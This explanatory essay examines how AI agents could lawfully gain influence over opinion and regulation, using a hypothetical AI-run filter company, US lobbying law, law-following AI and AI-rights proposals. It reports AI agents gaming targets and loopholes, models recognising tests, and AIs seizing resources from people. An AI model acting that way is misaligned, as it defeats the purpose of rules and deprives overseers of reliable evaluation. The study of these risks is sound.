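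Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, came closer to a culture that AIs pass on without people. Agents posted, commented and voted on one another's posts while people looked on. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them, roughly 88 agents each. Wiz also found that people could post while posing as agents, and owners could tell their agents what to write, so a popular post was poor evidence of what agents would copy on their own. A better test would give agents no instructions about content and track which posts they repeated.

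### Who decides what people read about?

Someone who relies on an assistant for news may never see what it leaves out. Suppose one of the parents asks for the five most important local stories each morning. If the hearing on the lead rule ranks sixth, the assistant omits it without saying anything false, and the parent has no reason to complain. The parent's instructions influence which stories it picks, but so do the company's default settings and the sources the assistant can read. Kulveit and colleagues expect creators to cater to AI, much as they already cater to the algorithms that recommend videos.

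Velez and colleagues' experiment happened to show how much a company can steer what people discuss with its chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60 percent. At the earlier pace, this would have taken 11 weeks longer. Users could still talk about whatever they liked, and few would have thought of a suggested question as political influence. The effect on their opinions was still tiny, so steering people toward a topic doesn't necessarily change what they think about it.

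Crude attempts to sway people through an AI assistant are easier to notice than subtle ones. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. They might not have noticed an assistant that mentioned one side's arguments slightly more often when the subject came up.

AI companies can also influence public debate by deciding what their models refuse to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that this would give the companies power even if everyone had equal access to the best models. If a model readily argued for cheaper filter testing but gave only cautious answers about stricter rules, the water-filter company would gain an advantage over the parents without spending anything. Researchers could look for such differences by asking a model to argue both sides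 of many issues and comparing the results.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Opinions that change in one conversation often drift back.

| Who tried to persuade people | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on political issues (2025 study) | Counted as 100% | 36–42% after one month |
| AI, on political issues (2026 study) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
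| People, in the same study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |
| A chatbot, in favour of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

AI's effects don't seem to fade faster than those of people, but they still become small. This matters less just before an election, when an effect needs to last only a few days. Regular conversations with AI might also renew the effect, although nobody has shown that people would choose to have them.

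People can discount what a chatbot tells them if they distrust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Labels that only say AI wrote a message haven't been found to make it less persuasive. But in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, people found emotional personal posts much less genuine after AI had retold them, and felt less connected to the writer.

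Older media also made culture more uniform. Printing helped to standardise spelling, and national radio and television gave millions of people the same programmes, accents and jokes. Cultures still kept producing new styles, partly because people grew bored with the old ones. Chatbots resemble early broadcasting in that a few sources reach a very large audience. But people who watched the same news programme could discuss it the next day, while each chatbot user sees a different answer. These differences could preserve variety, or they could make a slant shared by all the answers harder to spot.

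AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still down two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials. But chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who writes the instructions.

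Some experiments have tested whether AI can make people less divided. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to draft statements that a divided group could agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that played supporters of one party but took positions people associate with the other, and found that talking to them could reduce polarisation.

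An AI assistant can improve a political argument without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their opinions on policy stayed the same.

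## How far does obeying the law limit an AI's influence?

A company usually breaks no US law by setting its chatbot to bring up arguments the company favours, or by sending an agency 40 separate objections to a draft rule. Some writers find this less worrying than it sounds, because they think people would be safe from most of the harms they fear from AI if AI systems obeyed the same laws as everyone else.

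### The case that law is enough

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for friends, cheap goods and safety from theft, and few would choose by studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson argues that people should think about future robots in the same way, and want capable robots that keep the law and settle disputes peacefully, whatever else they care about. Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property.

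This works only if robots use the same law among themselves, which gives them their own reasons to preserve it. In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. Hanson also assumes that the law people rely on will last. The first essay mentions that residents of a democracy might worry about immigrants voting to overturn the law, but does not explain what would stop robots from getting it changed. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, adds that people would gain far less from trading with AI than from having AI that wanted what they want.

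In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that theft would be a poor strategy even for an AI that wanted only to make paperclips and was about as capable as a person. It could make no more paperclips if someone caught it and switched it off, and it could buy or make them openly if it were allowed to own property. Barnett assumes that such an AI can't overpower people and that trade can serve most aims an AI might have. The argument doesn't cover an AI that values stealing for its own sake, though Barnett expects such AIs to be rare.

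The argument guive makes about Alaska's property applies even when human labour is worthless. If AIs seized people's property, each AI would have to wonder whether its own would be next. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his cart. The argument depends on AI gaining power gradually and on there being many separate AIs that can't coordinate perfectly. In January 2026, guive estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of a sudden explosion in AI abilities, driven by AI improving its own software. A single AI that became more powerful than everyone else would not need to reassure other owners that their property was safe.

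AIs might also have less use for law than people do. According to the abstract of a 2024 Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, rules help people because people forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large groups. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. If they found a better way to keep the peace among themselves, Hanson's shared law would lose its most powerful supporters.

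Even if every assumption behind these arguments holds, AIs' obedience to the law would mainly protect people's safety and property. Hanson expects people to have a "comfortable if not central" place in a world run by robots. Similarly, a couple who retire abroad may be safe but have no say over the motorway the government plans to build behind their house.

### One campaign, act by act

To see what the law rules out, suppose a federal agency has proposed the lead rule, and the filter company, which AI agents run for its owner, wants to stop it.

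| What the company does | US federal law | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Comments under other people's names | Forbidden | It may comment anonymously |
| Pays an official to drop the rule | Forbidden | It may argue with the official as much as it likes |
| Pays a blogger and hides the payment | Forbidden for product endorsements | Paid opinions about a rule often need no disclosure online |
| Sends a million truthful comments | Protected | The agency may group the repeats |
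| Gives legislators a model bill | Protected | Lobbyists may have to register |
| Brings test lawsuits | Protected | The suits must not be baseless |
| Runs a news site | Protected | It can be liable for damaging falsehoods |
| Spends on elections | Allowed if disclosed | It can't donate its own money to federal candidates |

A law-abiding AI would refuse to do some harmful things that people have done. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime if the statement matters to the agency's decision. The AI therefore could not invent worried residents or use real people's names without permission, as several people said had happened in the CiviClick case. Bribery law prohibits less than many people assume. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting is not in itself an "official act" of the kind a bribe must buy.

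If a company pays a blogger to praise its filters, consumer protection law requires the blogger to disclose the payment. No general federal rule requires disclosure when the company pays for an opinion about the lead rule, although radio and television stations must say who paid for what they broadcast. The company can also publish a news site without disclosing that it owns the site. Printed magazines that use the post office's cheaper rate for periodicals must publish their owners' names once a year, but this requirement doesn't apply to websites.

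Since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), companies have been able to spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against candidates if they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. They have to report this spending once it exceeds $250 in a year. A company can't donate to federal candidates itself, but it can set up a fund that does and ask its owners, its managers and their families to contribute. The filter company has one owner and no human managers, so it would have hardly anyone to ask, and this is one of the few ways that having no staff reduces a company's influence.

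### Who counts as a lobbyist?

A careful company would probably register as a lobbyist, but one run almost entirely by AI might not have to, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act's registration requirement depends on whether a human lobbyist is involved. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbyist* defines a lobbyist as "any individual" whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of their work for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. The statute's text on GovInfo requires a company to register its in-house lobbying if at least one of its employees is a lobbyist. The House's *Lobbying Activities* likewise describes a lobbying firm as having one or more such individuals.

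An AI agent is probably not an "individual" under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, which requires a lobbyist to be one. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" means a human being in patent law, so an AI system can't be an inventor. The lobbying law also uses different words for a client, which may be any "person or entity".

The company's owner could count as a lobbyist only if the company paid her, she contacted officials herself, and she reached the 20 percent threshold. For someone who works full time, that is about 104 hours in a quarter. If agents did the research and drafting and she spent ten hours approving letters, she would fall far short. The company could then contact every member of Congress without registering, as long as no other person did enough of the work. No court appears to have decided such a case.

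Even a company with a human lobbyist doesn't have to register if it spends little enough on lobbying. The U.S. House of Representatives' guidance sets the quarterly limit at $16,000 of spending for in-house lobbying and $3,500 of income for a lobbying firm. Comments that answer an agency's published request don't count as lobbying contacts under the Act, so the company could send its million comments without registering. The Act also doesn't cover most efforts to get the public to write to officials.

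Many people who must register break the rules. In 2025, GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that 21 percent of quarterly reports included lobbyists who had not properly disclosed earlier government jobs. Between 2015 and 2024, officials referred 3,566 cases of missing quarterly reports to federal prosecutors, and about 63 percent were still awaiting further action in December 2024. A law-abiding AI would file every report on time. It could comply better than human lobbyists wherever the Act applies, but the public might learn nothing about lobbying the Act doesn't cover.

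### Petitions, lawsuits and speech

The US Constitution protects the right of people and companies to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against trucking companies, and some of the firm's material appeared to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law, which protects competition, did not forbid the campaign, even though it was partly deceptive and aimed to hurt competitors. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after this ruling and a 1965 case about a miners' union, companies may generally seek government action even if their purpose is to weaken a rival. The doctrine doesn't excuse separate crimes, such as bribery.

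The doctrine also covers lawsuits, except for shams. In 1993, the Supreme Court defined a sham as a suit that no reasonable person could expect to win and that someone brings to burden a competitor with the legal process. In an earlier case, it had been willing to treat a long series of baseless claims as an abuse. These limits would stop an agent that sued at random, but they would do much less against one that examined 10,000 possible suits and brought the 300 with a reasonable chance of winning. Each suit would be legitimate, although together they could occupy the agency's lawyers for years.

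Companies also have free speech rights. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred companies from spending money to influence many referendums. It reasoned that speech can be just as valuable to the public when it comes from a company. By that reasoning, the filter company's truthful articles are protected whether the owner writes them herself or pays an agency to write them.

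Legal scholars disagree about whether free speech rights protect text that AI writes. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with free speech rights is communicating, because the chatbot has no such rights, its developer doesn't know what it will write, and the user didn't think of the answer. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the text should be protected, mainly because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. In 2025, in an early ruling in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case will not resolve the question.

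This dispute may matter less for the filter company than for a public chatbot. Even on Salib's view, the company could probably make an article its own speech by having a person read and approve it. It is less clear whether a million comments that no one at the company had read would also count as its speech. If courts decided that they didn't, Congress would have much more freedom to restrict them.

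The European Union's rules are stricter in several ways. Its Transparency Register covers any person or organisation that tries to influence EU policy, however little human time is involved, and those who don't register can't meet commissioners. Paid political messages must name their sponsors, even if the message is about a proposed law and not an election. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. With one human editor, the company could publish its articles without an AI label.

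### Why compliance may restrain AI less than people

Kolt describes three roles for AI agents in a legal system. They are subjects of law when they keep or break it, consumers when they use contracts and courts, and producers and enforcers when they draft, interpret or apply law. The argument that law is enough is mostly about the first role, but agents in the filter company's campaign also use the law and try to change it.

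Many forms of influence have no legal limit because the human effort they required already limited them. Congress had no reason to cap the number of detailed comments a company could send when each one took a week to write. The spending threshold for registering as a lobbyist has a similar weakness. Suppose a well-researched letter to a legislator costs $400 with human staff and $2 with AI. For $16,000 a quarter, a company could then send 8,000 letters instead of 40. Kolt warns more generally that billions of agents could take actions that are individually harmless but collectively destructive.

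When AI makes enforcement easier, the law can also become stricter than lawmakers intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of Europe's data protection rules. Regulators enforce these selectively, and automated monitoring could apply some of them far more aggressively than legislators meant. Kolt fears that AI enforcement could make civil disobedience impossible. If the parents held a march without a permit, an AI system could identify everyone who took part from camera footage and fine them the same evening. This would reduce the influence of people who protest in small unlawful ways, but not that of a company that keeps to the letter of the law.

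AI is also likely to find more of what a legal text leaves open. If the lead rule covers filters that a company "sells", the company could lease them to its subscribers instead. Suppose each idea for avoiding the rule has a 2 percent chance, *p*, of being both lawful and useful. The chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each idea has a 2 percent chance of working, a lawyer who has time to try ten has an 18 percent chance of success, while an agent that tries 200 has a 98 percent chance. The real gain would be smaller, because many of the 200 ideas would be variations on one another and would fail for the same reason. But large companies already pay tax lawyers to search like this, and Kolt points out that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that meet a target without serving its purpose.

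Finally, those who obey a law can try to change it. Suppose the rule passes and the company tests its filters every year. It then persuades the agency to require a test only every five years, and later to make testing voluntary. The company would comply fully throughout, even after the rule had stopped requiring anything. A commenter on Barnett's post similarly wrote that an AI facing a rule it dislikes will consider ways around it "or how to get the rule changed".

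People also try to change the law, and democracy depends on it. The parents are doing so as much as the company is. The worry is that AI could make most of the changes, and Kolt explains how this might happen even without lobbying. An agent that drafts cryptocurrency rules could make them more lenient for agents that trade cryptocurrency. If the same few models wrote laws and helped interpret them, one model's bias could affect both. AI might also write rules faster than people could learn them, or set standards of care that only AI could meet.

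A small precedent already exists in the document that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, which the company calls a constitution, though it isn't a law. Anthropic employees and several Claude models are its named authors, and the models often supplied first drafts. Kolt stresses that the models did not scheme to get this role; people invited them to take part.

### What could close the gaps?

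Courts sometimes reject clever readings of the law. In the late 1920s, Evelyn Gregory created a company that existed for six days, just long enough to pass some shares to her at a lower tax rate. Although she had followed the wording of the tax rules on company reorganisations, the Supreme Court made her pay the higher rate in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) because the transaction had no business purpose. Congress later wrote a related test into the tax code. A court could similarly treat the filter leases as sales. Courts also read a duty of good faith into nearly every contract, so the company couldn't use an obscure clause to deprive its subscribers of what they had paid for.

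These doctrines are weakest where the company has the most political influence. Although a judge can ask whether a company that existed for six days had any purpose besides saving tax, a judge can't penalise a truthful comment for aiming only to weaken a rule, because that is what such comments are for. In criminal cases, judges also tend to resolve serious ambiguity in the law in favour of the accused.

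Legislatures can respond to new methods of influence, but they may take a long time. Congress passed a general lobbying law in 1946. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the law but interpreted it so narrowly that many lobbyists escaped it, and Congress did not replace it until 1995, 41 years after the ruling. At that pace, a legislature couldn't keep up with AI agents that found new gaps every week, and the company using them could also lobby against each correction.

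Congress could extend lobbying disclosure to AI by changing a few words, and the *Harriss* decision suggests that courts would allow this. It could not simply forbid truthful comments, but it could let agencies read only the first 50 pages from each company. Agencies have to consider comments because Congress told them to, and the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution doesn't oblige officials to listen to everyone who speaks to them. The filter company would still have the right to send a million comments but would gain little by doing so.

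### AI built to follow the law

Some scholars want developers to build respect for the law into AI agents, so that less depends on catching violations afterwards. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose agents that serve their users but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent might have neither reason. Governments are also hard to sue, so O'Keefe and colleagues would first require law-following agents in high-stakes uses such as government.

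Advocates of law-abiding AI prefer law to values that developers choose because the public has more say over the law. In early 2024, Google's image generator drew racially diverse pictures when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its politics. In a republic, people who dislike a law can at least vote for someone who promises to repeal it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes legal compliance as a lower bound that developers should combine with other methods.

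A law-following agent first has to work out what the law is. It could do this by predicting how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. They don't expect it to obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. If every agent followed the courts' latest interpretation, one district judge could change the behaviour of millions of agents in an afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving disputes over interpretation to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

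Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its purpose. An agent that followed the letter would lease the filters and skip the lead tests, while one that followed the purpose would test them, because the rule exists to keep lead out of drinking water. The second agent might also register as a lobbyist, since the disclosure law is meant to show the public who pays to influence officials.

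Following a law's purpose rather than its exact wording would remove many loopholes, but people often disagree about what the purpose is. Legislators who wrote "sells" may have left out leasing by accident, or as a concession to small firms that lease equipment. A law that divides costs between companies and consumers may be a compromise with no single purpose. An AI agent that decides such questions exercises some of a judge's power, and its developer has influenced how it decides. If millions of agents adopted the same reading, companies might treat it as the law before any court had considered it.

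Kolt connects this choice to an older debate about why people obey. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law through the eyes of a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system, people also use the law as a standard for judging their own and others' behaviour. An agent with Hart's attitude might respect the spirit of a rule even when nobody could punish it. But testers would struggle to tell such an agent apart from one that merely acts as if it had this attitude, especially since models can often recognise a test.

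Designing the agents to follow the law would prevent the first two acts in the filter company's campaign and ensure that the agents made every legally required disclosure. This is valuable protection against fraud and abuse of power. But it would not stop the million comments, the test lawsuits or the news site, which are all lawful and use rights that the Constitution protects for good reasons. Even an agent committed to the law's purpose might conclude that the right to petition exists so that companies like its own can be heard.

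### Rights to contract, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein would go further and give advanced AI systems some legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 point if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 points and the other gets none. Each side always gets one more point by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

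A right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm would let the two sides trade. If trade added 2 points to each side's score whenever both kept the peace, they would get 5 points each, and neither would do better any longer by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1 point instead of none. With these numbers, rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side also needs some reason to trust the other.

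Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. AIs might hire people for the same reason, even if AIs were better at every job. Whether they would depends on what they are short of. If they lack computer chips, they can pay people to do work that would otherwise use up chips. If they lack energy, which people also need to survive, the argument fails. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to take the energy and let people starve.

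Their proposal is meant to prevent violence, but it could also increase AI's lawful influence. An AI that could own property could pay for advertisements, one that could make contracts could hire a human lobbyist, and one that could sue could bring its own test cases. With these rights, AIs could shape the law as companies have, which is what Kolt fears.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should also have political rights, such as voting or free speech. Without these rights, a future government might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights meant little. But foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship own property in the United States, and the government doesn't tax it all away, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, which could let AIs gain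 power too quickly or without people noticing.

The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would keep human owners formally in charge. Every action it took would need a digital certificate, so courts could trace the action to the company and its owner, making it easier to punish the right company for fraud. The AIs running it would also have reason to obey the law, since paying damages would leave them less money for computing. But like Holmes's "bad man", they would be obeying to avoid the penalty, and that motive gives them no reason to pass up a loophole.

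Separating private rights from political ones may be harder for AI than for immigrants. A foreign company can't vote in US elections, and US law bars it from spending money on them, but it can pay American lobbyists to argue for the laws it wants. An AI that could own property but not vote could do the same. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to restrict how AIs spend their money as well as which rights they hold.

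## Why are some researchers not worried?

Some researchers accept that AI agents could gain a lot of influence lawfully but expect people to keep theirs. They point out that people can use AI agents too, that only people vote, and that institutions change slowly. Others think people probably will lose influence but doubt that this has to be bad.

### People can use AI too

If the filter company can use AI to find 40 good objections to the lead rule, the parents can use it to find 40 good answers. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) develops this idea for competition between people and AI systems with aims of their own. The assumption is that people whose AI serves them can copy any method other AIs use to gain influence, and so keep their share of it.

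The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening mark and then use the same method. The players can't both win, so the second player can't have such a method.

Christiano imagines that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and AI with other aims controls 1 percent. Building on work by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he supposes that people divide into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources and as good as the AI at gaining influence. The AI and each group should then expect to get about 1 percent of the influence, so people together should keep about 99 percent.

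The same reasoning works for a smaller majority. Suppose citizens hold 60 percent of a country's resources, such as money, land and computing power, and AI systems with other aims hold 40 percent. If the resources are split into five equal parts, citizens have three and the AI systems have two. If citizens use equally good AI to manage their parts the same way the AI systems manage theirs, each part should bring a fifth of the influence, so citizens should keep about 60 percent of it.

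The result changes if citizens get less influence out of each dollar. If a citizen's dollar is *e* times as effective as one that the AI systems control, the citizens' share of influence is:

0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4)

This is 60 percent when *e* is 1, 50 percent when *e* is two-thirds, and 43 percent when *e* is one half.

For *e* to stay near 1, citizens' AI has to be as good as the other side's and do what the citizens want. Citizens also need to see which methods work and be able to use them. Someone who needs a pension to pay the rent can't spend it on lobbying. When a method works only on a large scale, citizens have to cooperate, because three separate groups can't each copy a campaign that takes 40 percent of a country's resources.

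Even with equally good AI, some aims are easier to pursue than others. The filter company can see from its sales whether a campaign worked, but the parents want to protect their children's health, and the effects of lead may take years to show. AI systems could also reinvest almost everything they earn, while people have to live on some of their income. If the citizens' resources grew by 5 percent a year and the AI systems' by 8 percent, the citizens' share would fall from 60 to 50 percent in about 14 years and to 39 percent in 30.

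People are also slow to say what they want. Suppose a legislator will listen to arguments about the lead rule for ten days. The company's agents start at once, but the parents need four days to agree on what to ask for. If having only six days makes the parents 60 percent as effective, then *e* is 0.6, and even with 60 percent of the resources they get only 47 percent of the influence. The parents' assistant could save time by guessing what they want, but it would be making part of the decision for them.

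Defenders of the assumption answer that people could tell their AI to build up money and keep it under their control, and that they could decide later how to use it. This could work for investments, but the parents can't put off deciding what they want from a rule that the regulator will vote on next week.

An AI may also change the aims of the people who consult it. If the parents ask an assistant what they should want from the rule, it might persuade them that testing every five years is enough. It could then pursue that aim faithfully and well, and the formula would still give the parents their full share. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, secret persuasion hardly changed users' views over eight weeks. But those users weren't asking for advice, and people who do ask may be easier to influence.

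Experiments could measure *e* for particular tasks, such as writing comments on a rule, so this part of the disagreement is empirical. In court, judges dismissed complaints that showed signs of AI use more often than other complaints, which is limited evidence that a tool everyone can use doesn't make everyone equally effective. The claim that people's AI will remain as capable and loyal as the AI it competes with is a forecast, and Christiano isn't relaxed about it. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how soon extremely powerful AI could arrive.

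### People will still have the vote

Arbel and colleagues argue that people could still regulate and tax companies that AI runs, because AI agents can't vote. Voters can remove a government because they dislike the results, without reading draft laws or understanding an AI's reasoning. Votes are also harder to dilute than comments, because an AI agent can send a million comments but each person has one vote, however many computers a company owns.

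An election directly decides who holds office, but not the thousands of rules that US federal agencies issue each year. Its effect on the law also depends on what voters know, which candidates they can choose from and what officials do afterwards, and AI could take over much of the work at each of these stages. Voters would notice a large tax increase without help, but they can't taste lead in their water, so they need someone to tell them that the government has weakened the rule on lead. During the campaign, chatbots might change some voters' minds, as they did in the Canadian and Polish experiments. A new minister might then ask for options and get three AI-written drafts, none of which covers filter jugs.

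Voters could still punish a government for a disaster they could see for themselves, such as a food shortage. Voting therefore protects people better against absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure basic needs, than against a slow loss of influence over ordinary rules.

People have often kept formal power after losing real power. Roman citizens still elected officials under Augustus, the first emperor, who recommended candidates to them. In AD 14, his successor Tiberius moved these elections to the Senate, and the historian Tacitus wrote that the people's only protest was idle talk. British monarchs can still refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, partly because they had come to depend on Parliament for money.

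Formal powers can also help people recover real ones. Japan's emperors kept the right to appoint the shogun, the country's military ruler, through almost 700 years of mostly warrior rule. In 1868, rebel lords overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. But the emperor's title would have achieved little without the rebels' armies. If people kept the vote but governments no longer needed their work or taxes, voters might have no comparable power to back up their votes.

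None of these examples involved a modern democracy with secret ballots and competing parties, and in Britain power eventually passed to a much larger group of people. The examples show that a formal power can lose its practical effect, but not how likely this is to happen to the vote.

Governments may also continue to need human officials. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AI with general, human-level abilities wouldn't necessarily lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a new government would still have people to carry out its promises, and they could refuse unlawful orders.

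Researchers can measure how closely laws follow public opinion, and Gilens and Page's results suggest that the link was already weak on many issues before AI. Researchers can only forecast how much of that link would remain if AI ran campaigns and ministries. People also disagree about values, with some satisfied by the power to dismiss a bad government and others believing that citizens should help shape the laws it makes between elections.

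### Adoption is slow and institutions adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slower, more manageable change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects on society to take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

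These researchers distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and people's use of those products. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but companies still have to turn them into reliable products, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when factories reorganised around production lines. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

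Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable AI system has little power if people limit what it can access, audit its work and set it to shut down automatically when something goes wrong. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. Companies have their own reasons to keep control, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company known for safety, did better than its less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Where competition does reward carelessness, they expect regulation to help, as it did with food and aviation.

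Evidence from music supports part of this argument. AI songs quickly became a large share of uploads to Deezer, because people could upload them without any institution changing first. But their share of listening stayed small, partly because Deezer chose not to recommend them. People's everyday use of AI may also be fairly ordinary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, Lee Vinsel (2026) said people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

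The events of 2026 were harder to reconcile with slow change, at least in AI's abilities. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. METR noted that this estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the public.

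In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had already said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through this kind of feedback, known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But Narayanan didn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly, since the effects would still depend on how people used it. According to *at a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in June that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not.

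In their most recent answer, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They call institutions a source of stability that needs "serious reforms". They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

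The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came shortly after this statement but doesn't contradict it, because a computer can check a proof. In public life, an AI agent can find an arithmetical mistake in a draft rule and anyone can confirm it, but it is much harder to check whether the rule divides its costs fairly. If AI remains worse at work that is hard to check, people may keep doing that work for longer, though officials could also delegate it before AI is good at it, as the plans at the Department of Transportation suggest.

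Critics think the sceptics have been wrong too often. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who promise to reconsider once AI does something dramatic, then choose another test when it does. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025.

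Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions, including that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because people only had to change an opinion or donate pennies. They had already explained in their essay why tests with such low stakes prove little. The prediction offers the parents little comfort, though, because the filter company doesn't need residents to make a large sacrifice, only to believe that yearly tests aren't worth the money.

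Williams, who has some sympathy with the sceptics, says their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will change society, not the direction of the change. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow change, so decades of gradual adoption would be compatible with gradual disempowerment. *AI as Normal Technology* even describes part of how that disempowerment could happen. It warns that if a person has to approve every AI decision, they may become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor may win.

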